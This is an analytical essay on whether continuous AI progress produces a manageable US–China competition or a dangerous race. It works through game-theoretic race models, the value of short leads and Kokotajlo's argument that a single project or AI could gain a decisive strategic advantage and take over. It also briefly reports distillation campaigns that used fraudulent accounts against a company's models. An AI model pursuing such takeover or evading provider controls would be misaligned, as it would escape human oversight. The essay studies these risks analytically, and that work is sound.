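# Whether continuous AI progress yields a manageable competitive balance or a permanent arms race

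## The claim, its terms and who holds it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians in Washington often describe their rivalry as a race. Calling it a race assumes that it has a finish line. If the first country to cross that line gains lasting power over everyone else, both governments have reason to hurry, to spend less time on safety and, in the worst case, to attack a rival that is about to win. Some analysts deny that AI development has a finish line. They expect a long competition in which leads are small and soon lost, and some of them conclude that the two powers can manage it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union managed the Cold War. Critics of that conclusion often agree that there is no finish line, but argue that a competition without an end still has dangerous moments, and has more of them the longer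 it lasts.

### The optimistic argument

The hopeful conclusion rests on a chain of five steps:

1. AI systems improve in small steps that outsiders can see.
2. A rival can match each step before the leader has time to exploit it.
3. No single step therefore decides the contest.
4. Because no step is decisive, neither government feels much pressure to strike first or to neglect safety.
5. With that pressure low, the governments can bargain over limits.

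*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two American law professors for the legal affairs site Lawfare, comes closest to stating the claim in full. Arbel and Tokson rely mainly on how quickly knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release itself showed that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts toward it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Rivals also learn by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite a report by the American company Anthropic that three Chinese companies ran distillation campaigns against its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

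They concede that some technologies spread slowly. A few producers have held their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and unwritten know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public interfaces and researchers who change jobs.

This evidence is mainly about how fast rivals copy, and it is much weaker evidence that the steps are small. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that o1 broke with the older approach and surprised the industry. If rivals can copy even a large step in four months, its size may matter less, but it then matters a great deal whether a leader could do something irreversible in that time.

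### Continuous does not mean slow

Progress is continuous when capability improves in steps small enough that no single one transforms what AI can do. It is discontinuous when a single step does, for example if a laboratory found a method that turned a mediocre system directly into an overwhelming one. Either kind of progress can be fast or slow.

If AI progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap between their systems' capabilities grows. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months and the follower trails by L months. The leader's score is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a six-month lag, the leader scores about 1.4 times as high as the follower if capability doubles every twelve months, four times as high if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as high if it doubles every month. Progress is smooth in all three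 cases, and the follower always reaches each level exactly six months after the leader.

Even if AI progress is continuous, one competitor could still gain a decisive lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument of this kind in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. His argument requires very fast growth, but not a sudden jump.

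### The case for a finish line

Amadori and colleagues call the wider position the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research, so that human researchers no longer limit the pace. They think whoever reaches this stage first, even by a little, would extend its lead. The leader would then use its systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, effective missile defenses and very large drone swarms. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title is his word for AI that far exceeds human ability.

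The doctrine has an easily missed gap, because rapid growth alone does not make a lead permanent. Two countries on the same growth path stay the same number of months apart however steep the path becomes. The difference between their systems may become huge, but the follower eventually reaches the leader's current level. The leader has to use its advantage to make it permanent, and Amadori and colleagues include that step. In their account, the winner uses force, or the threat of force, to stop every other AI program.

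Arbel and Tokson reach the same point from the opposing position. A country could win in a lasting sense, they write, only by conquering its competitor, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Their claim that the race has no finish line therefore holds only if nobody takes such a step. They think the attempt would be catastrophic and probably futile, since many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network and are hard to disrupt by cyberattack. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". They mainly disagree about whether a temporary lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power. They also disagree about self-improving AI, where Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader.

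The US government describes AI as a race that can be won, though it defines the prize more loosely. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", set "dominance" as the goal and compared the contest to the space race. According to the passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, the winner will gain influence over global standards and broad economic and military benefits, which is much less than control of the world. Officials nonetheless count the lead in months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The same piece puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind.

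### Other reasons to doubt that anyone wins

Colin Kahl of Stanford University rejects the idea of a single finish line for a different reason. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, he argues that the competition is splitting into several domains, including the most advanced models, chips and data centers, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not carry over to the others. By his figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, yet the two countries' best models barely differ on many everyday tasks. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas and the United States settles into a long competition while working with China on shared risks. His argument supports the claim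 that nobody wins outright, but it does not depend on AI advancing in small steps. It also leaves open whether one domain, such as cyber operations, could matter far more than the rest in a crisis.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees AI competition as a marathon rather than a sprint. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race and should aim at diffusion, the spread of AI through the whole economy. He told the South China Morning Post, in *China vs. USA* (2026), that this marathon lasts decades "with no obvious finish line". He compares AI to electricity, which raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo. That history is a good guide to long-run economic power but a poor guide to the case that worries pessimists, a military capability that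 a government could use within weeks of acquiring it.

Some accounts of Chinese thinking fit a contest without a winner better than a sprint. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Farquharson, in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, summarizes a Chinese argument that the country should seek approximate parity and keep pace in the most urgent areas. One analyst's testimony and one published argument cannot establish what Beijing intends, and a government content with parity today could change its mind if frontier AI began to advance faster.

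### Windows of advantage

The strongest reply to the optimistic argument agrees that there is no finish line but draws the opposite lesson. In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race has a clear finish line, the runners' positions before the end do not matter, and the result is permanent. A marathon is one example, and they suggest that colonizing the Moon is another, because later arrivals would struggle to dislodge the first settlers. An indefinite race has no clear finish line, relative position matters throughout, and a competitor can reverse any loss. Their examples are the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which each hiker only needs to outrun the other, and the Anglo-German naval race before 1914.

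They see AI as an indefinite race and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China at all times. Their reason is what the historian Nicholas Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to worsen. If Chinese leaders believed they were level with the United States but did not expect that to last, they might move against Taiwan while they could.

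This is an objection to the step from "no lead is decisive" to "nobody is tempted to strike". A window of advantage, a limited period in which one side can do something to the other that it could not do before or after, is dangerous because it will close. In the Taiwan example, the temptation to strike comes from expected decline, and it arises at parity, the condition that optimists regard as safe. "Reversible" also describes only the ranking of the competitors. Germany recovered from its defeat in the First World War, but that did not undo the war. The weak part of the case is its evidence. Prasad and Welch cite Japan in 1941 and Nationalist China in 1937, whose leaders feared for their country's whole strategic position, and assume that a lead of a few months in AI would frighten a government as much.

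Another problem with their advice is that the two countries cannot both follow it. If each insists on being ahead, each one's precautions become a threat to the other. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create this dilemma where none existed, because each new investment looks like proof of hostile intent. But this argument also weakens their own side's case, because governments act on what they believe, and a false belief in a finish line could produce the same pressure to strike first as a real one.

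### Accumulating risk

Even if a rivalry is never very dangerous at any one moment, the risk accumulates over time. A contest with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year has about a 40 percent chance over fifty years, if the annual risk never changes. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation is a problem for anyone reassured by the prospect of a competition that lasts decades. People who make this reply can accept that every step is small and that rivals match it promptly, but they deny that weak pressure to cut corners is weak enough to be safe.

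One counterargument is that a long contest rewards care. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as partly a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, avoiding disasters helps a country compete. The argument is strongest for harms that fall on the careless country itself, because a government has less reason to prevent an accident that would mostly hurt others.

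### Resistance to negotiated limits

The optimist's goal is strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to build more. The last reply is that low pressure may make talks possible, but an agreement also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping it. The Cold War agreements, the usual model, dealt largely with missiles and launchers that each side could count. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June of two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also includes contributors' doubts about traditional arms control.

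The strength of this point depends partly on windows of advantage. A loosely verified agreement might survive if a lead is worth little, because cheating would then gain little, but even a small violation matters if a few months' lead could be used for an attack.

### Planning without knowing which view is right

Jake Sullivan, National Security Adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman, a law student who built AI systems in government, take neither side. Their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reposted on the site Kritik Bakis, asks whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for a time as "bounded and jagged" intelligence, strong in some tasks and poor in others. It also asks whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Each of the three questions has two possible answers,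 which gives eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A struggle to reach and secure the frontier first |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation; defense and resilience matter most |
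| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period of American supremacy |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G networks |

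The optimistic argument depends on countries being able to catch up easily. It is strong in Worlds Seven and Eight, where no country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long. It is harder to defend in World Three. Copying is also quick there, but Sullivan and Feldman warn that letting others arrive first, even briefly, would open "a meaningful window of vulnerability".

They also think fear would lead governments to negotiate, whereas the optimist expects calm to come first. In World One, they think a deal on mutual restraint would be fragile because of distrust, poor verification and the rewards for breaking it. In World Three, they think a deal would still be difficult to enforce but more viable, because both governments would see the danger of proliferation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative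 risks to a game-theoretic model could create conditions for cooperation. Aschenbrenner proposes a third route to a deal, in which the United States offers China terms once it is clear that China will lose.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. The scheme helps expose assumptions, but its choice between acceleration and a plateau leaves little room for steady AI progress, which is the case the optimists have in mind. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each axis could be a spectrum.

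Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Formal models show which conclusions follow from the presence or absence of a finish line, and calculations of lead times estimate what an advantage of a few months could achieve. Measurements of AI systems can test whether progress is gradual and visible and how soon followers catch up. Evidence on how governments behave under pressure comes from statistics on past arms races, the naval rivalries before and after the First World War, the Cold War competition in multiple-warhead missiles, and war games and experiments. Risk estimates address what happens when a rivalry lasts for decades. Evidence on whether anyone could agree on limits and keep to them comes from technical work on verification and from what governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026.

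## Formal models of races with and without a finish line

A formal model of a race specifies what each competitor can do and how each combination of their choices would benefit or harm each of them. It can then be used to derive what self-interested competitors would choose. Most models of an AI race include a finish line. Comparing them with models that have no finish line, or in which competitors don't know where it is, helps show how much of the danger comes from the finish line.

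### When one team wins everything

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first AI. They assume that this AI will be very powerful, so each team wants to finish first, and that teams can speed up by neglecting safety.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The safety level is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

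Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will accept defeat only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent when the lead is 0.5 and 90 percent when it is 0.1. Closely matched teams take more risk because even a small precaution could let the weaker team overtake the leader.

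Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the two-team formula, higher enmity (e) lowers the safety level the leader can maintain. Extra teams tend to shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random across a fixed range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

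They also find, to their surprise, that information about rivals increases the risk. A team that does not know how far along its rival is cannot tell exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, trace this result to two assumptions: that teams know precisely what they must do to outdo each other, and that doing slightly more brings the whole prize with certainty. The model therefore gives reason to worry about parity in a race with a clear finish line, but it leaves open whether parity is dangerous when a small lead wins little.

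### Repeating the game

*Racing to the precipice* models teams that compete once. In a contest with no finish line, rivals compete repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for racing now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no country's interest, but they begin with a payoff table that represents the view of people who favor it. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither races than if both race.

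Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking and do not repeat the game. The calculations below are an illustration that uses their table but repeats the game and treats the points as exact quantities. Suppose each country holds back until the other races, and then races forever, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that races first gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Its choice depends on its discount factor, the value it places on a point in the next round relative to a point now. Mutual restraint holds if the discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

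Secrecy raises that threshold. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 4 points in each round before the punishment starts, and the required discount factor becomes 0.5^(1/k). That is about 0.71 for two rounds and 0.84 for four. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how quickly each rival can see what the other is doing, which can only be determined by measurement.

If a decisive breakthrough ends the game in any given round with probability q, future punishment counts for less because it may never come. A country with a discount factor of 0.9 will still hold back if 0.9 × (1 − q) is at least 0.5, so restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.44. If cheating also goes unseen for four rounds, restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.07.

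Even the figure of 0.44 is generous, because it assumes that the breakthrough ends the game without rewarding anyone. Suppose instead that the breakthrough is worth 100 points to the country that gets it. A country racing alone gets it, and if both make the same choice, each has an equal chance. Restraint then fails once q exceeds about 0.08, even if each country sees cheating after a single round. A finish line can thus undermine cooperation even if both governments think they are unlikely to reach it soon.

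Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If both countries start by racing and each expects the other to continue, neither gains by stopping alone. A known end date is worse because nobody can punish a cheater in the last round. Both countries therefore race in that round, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

### Changing the payoffs

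Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum escape the dilemma in another way, by revising the payoffs in three cumulative steps.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing brings greater catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

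Greater risks leave the prisoner's dilemma in place, but they would make restraint easier in a repeated game. Mutual racing becomes a harsher punishment, so the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The lower reward for racing alone depends partly on progress being continuous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive strategic advantage may require a long lead, such as having level 30 when competitors are at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a capability level that gives its owner such an advantage over anyone even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better in every case. Racing and restraint now have the same payoff against a country that holds back, but against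 a country that races, racing still yields 1 and restraint 0, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race.

The benefits of cooperation change the game more. If mutual restraint is worth 5 points, the best response to restraint is restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, and the main obstacle is now trust. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same.

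Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count competition as a race only if a decisive strategic advantage is at stake. They write that a race needs a goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race in gross domestic product. Without such a goal, the loser could eventually catch up and would have less to fear. A table of fixed payoffs, however, cannot represent a temporary advantage.

### Shifts in power and preventive war

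The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why an expected loss of power can lead to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. The commitment problem is that a country growing stronger cannot bind itself to honor today's settlement once it has the power to demand a better one. Its rival may then launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later.

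Whether a bargain can prevent the attack depends on the size and speed of the shift. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 point a year forever, or 10 points in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The declining country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today and would lose 2 points by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 points to it. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most this year's full point, and from next year it can expect only what it could then gain by fighting.

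Suppose fighting now is worth 3 points to the country, but its chance of winning will drop by 20 percentage points within a year. War next year would be worth only 1 point, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points, and the country attacks now. If the same drop comes in four yearly steps of five percentage points, war next year is worth 2.5 points and waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 points. That is more than fighting now is worth, so a peaceful bargain exists, and one also exists at each later step.

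The numbers are invented, but the result directly supports the optimistic argument, because only the sudden loss of power causes a war even though the total loss is the same in both cases. However, the decline must be slow as well as smooth. If the declining country loses ten percentage points a year, waiting is worth at most 2.8 points, so it attacks even though no single year brings a dramatic change. The bargain in the gradual case also requires the rising country to hand over at least three-quarters of the first year's prize, and both governments to agree on how fast power is shifting.

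Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AGI race. They consider it especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AGI for domination. Countries that believe the race has a finish line expect a very large shift in power, because they think the loser will have no bargaining strength left.

### The size of the gap

The commitment problem also affects peaceful deals over research. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper models two countries, one of which starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each round, both decide whether to do research, which may bring a discovery with immediate benefits but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. At some point a discovery produces "transformative AI", which benefits the country that made the discovery and harms the other. The race therefore has a finish line, but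 neither country knows in advance which discovery it will be.

The two countries can avoid a race by making a deal. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either country breaks the deal, both race from then on. Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

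Whether the trade works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard far enough behind will not race, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those benefits are larger, even a distant laggard keeps researching to get them, and a trade may be possible only when the gap is neither too large nor too small, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the trade because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two discoveries, both countries accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, the countries race whatever the gap.

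Higher stakes can make an agreement easier. In the same example, a country that loses the race loses 4 points a round. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1 point, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader never offers it. The leader has to fear defeat before it will give something up to avoid a race, which conflicts with the optimist's expectation that governments bargain best under low pressure.

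Paying the laggard often fails where sharing technology works. If the laggard stops research in return for payments, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before that point. The leader foresees that in turn, so the deal collapses at the outset. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

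These results count against simply recommending either a close race or a long lead. A follower who is nearly level may be too hopeful to stop, while a leader who is far ahead may have no reason to offer anything.

Better information can help here, unlike in *Racing to the precipice*, because a country can punish cheating only if it notices it. But Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Secret work still costs money and can cause an accident that reveals it, and the laggard has less reason to do it if transformative AI is probably far off. RAND researchers cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, as evidence that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation.

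### Accelerate or hold steady

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. When only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

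A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, and in a coordination game if c exceeds the gain. In the coordination game, each country does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Some invented values show how the speed of copying could matter. Let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.3 and c be 6. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, which is well above c, so both countries race. If the follower can soon reproduce the leader's system, second place becomes more valuable. If B rises to 80, the gain falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which is less than c, and mutual care becomes stable. In this model, the optimist's claim about fast followers means that A and B are close.

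Mutual acceleration also remains stable, partly because of how Abraham and colleagues define the risk. A single accelerating country creates the whole cost c, so its rival adds no danger by accelerating too. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely.

They also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect ordinary returns from AI. Let C be the return to each when both are careful, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries choose one pace and keep to it, mutual care is stable when

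C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

With the original values (B = 20), the expression in square brackets equals 10. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from being careful must be at least 10 points higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 1 percent, it must be only about 0.1 points higher.

When the finish line is remote, the prize matters little and the countries respond mainly to ordinary returns. This supports the optimistic view only if mutual care brings higher ordinary returns than mutual acceleration, in which case countries that can retaliate may sustain restraint. If acceleration brings the higher returns, for example through exports or better weapons, they have no reason to stop and would race indefinitely without expecting anyone to win.

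Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so their model still contains one large step. It can represent a long approach to that step, but not a world where the step never happens.

### Racing without a reason to race

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that most of these situations are really races. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) compares three simple games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player with more weapons takes 10 units from the other. Building is always the better choice. In a "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody gains by building, even if a rival might build.

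In Grace's intermediate game, building carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. A player who builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, and two players who both build expect to lose 6 each. A player who abstains while the other builds expects to lose 10. Each should therefore do whatever the other does. Extending her arithmetic to other probabilities shows that building is best whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, matching the rival is best between 45 and 90 percent, and abstaining is best whatever the rival does above 90 percent. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, so these percentages are not evidence about real AI.

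She also offers a case in which caution is best even against a rival who is certainly racing. In this case, AI built without any safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work, but half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In her spreadsheet model, the cautious player should put all its effort into safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety outweighs the lost chance of winning. In an essay for TIME, she adds other facts that could change the best choice, including how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

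Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. If chess champions play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, it is not really a chess tournament. She likens AI developers to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid another will get the treasure first, though the horses may be full of enemy soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify endangering others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

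Her objection weakens any argument that infers the players' incentives from their haste. It is less reassuring if governments disagree about the danger. In her intermediate game, suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 50 percent. The confident government builds whatever the other does. The worried one knows this and builds too, because it expects to lose 6 units by building and 10 by abstaining. Her case also depends on AI itself being dangerous, so better safety methods, by reducing that danger, could move the players back toward an ordinary arms race.

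### Where the payoffs come from

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing three payoffs. They give reasons for each change but measure none of the payoffs, and someone who rejected those reasons could change them back. The other models' results also follow from assumed payoffs, so the mathematics cannot show which game the United States and China are playing.

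The models also simplify the players. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single decision maker and assume that both see the same risks and rewards, while real governments must deal with companies, rival agencies and poor information. Experiments could test whether people under pressure choose as these models assume.

The models are more useful for identifying what to measure: how much power could shift in a year, how long a rival could hide its progress, how likely a decisive breakthrough is, and how much worse second place is than first.

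## Calculations of what a short lead is worth

A lead of a few months in AI could be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how fast AI improves while the lead lasts. If the follower lags by L months and capability doubles every D months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. Even smooth progress can give the leader a temporary advantage, because it has each new capability L months before the follower does.

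### Gaps in capability and gaps in time

The table shows what happens to a four-month lag when progress speeds up. In one case the follower stays four months behind, and in the other its lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

| Capability doubles every | Gap if the lag stays at four months | Lag if it shrinks in proportion | Gap if it shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2 times | Four months | 2 times |
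| Two months | 4 times | Two months | 2 times |
| One month | 16 times | One month | 2 times |

Doubling times this short are a serious forecast. In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gave roughly even odds that AI would go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. If the transition took three years, a follower six months behind would start it when the leader was a sixth of the way through, but if it took three months, the leader would finish before the follower started.

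Davidson and Daniel Eth later estimated how much faster AI software would improve if AI took over AI research. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) summarizes their figures. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and automation might make that progress three to six times as fast. The gap produced by a constant four-month lag would then grow from 1.6 times to between 4 and 16 times.

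A larger capability gap does not give the leader more time to use it. Suppose the leader needs two months to turn a new capability into a working weapon and deploy it. If the follower is four months behind, the leader has two months left before the follower has the same capability. If the follower is one month behind, the leader has no time left, however fast AI is improving. The leader could regain time if AI also shortens the preparation, or if the follower needs extra time to build a defense after it catches up. The value of a short lead therefore depends on whether lags shrink as progress speeds up and on how long it takes to turn capability into power.

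### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered the best-known argument that gradual progress could let one project dominate. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Forecasters call this a soft takeoff because growth is continuous and many projects share in it.

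Kokotajlo first estimated that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

He then explained how a project might keep such a lead. In his model, each project can publish its innovations or hoard them, and it can use everything public plus its own secrets. The leader only has to keep more secrets than any single rival, even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States. He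 thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over.

Kokotajlo's historical comparison has weaknesses. Readers objected that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied a 1939 army with enough fuel and steel, and that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, yet failed politically. Kokotajlo also miscalculated when he equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast, and a four-month lead only if it were at least 90 times as fast.

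Christiano objected in the comments that a project that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, so one that hoards everything should fall behind. He also argued that a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined, and that at that size it would be a coalition of states. Kokotajlo answered that investors can fund a secretive project for several years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for one. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His objections therefore count much more against a company taking over than against a state doing so.

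Kokotajlo later found a different flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the follower acquires 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, which puts the leader one year ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower acquires 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. The leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks to stay a year ahead.

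He compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the constant lag in the table, and it holds only if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

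Kokotajlo concluded that when many projects contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them gaining a decisive advantage. This substantially supports the optimists, but only while research stays distributed. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough to gain such an advantage. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "maybe". If it does, a shrinking time lag is less reassuring.

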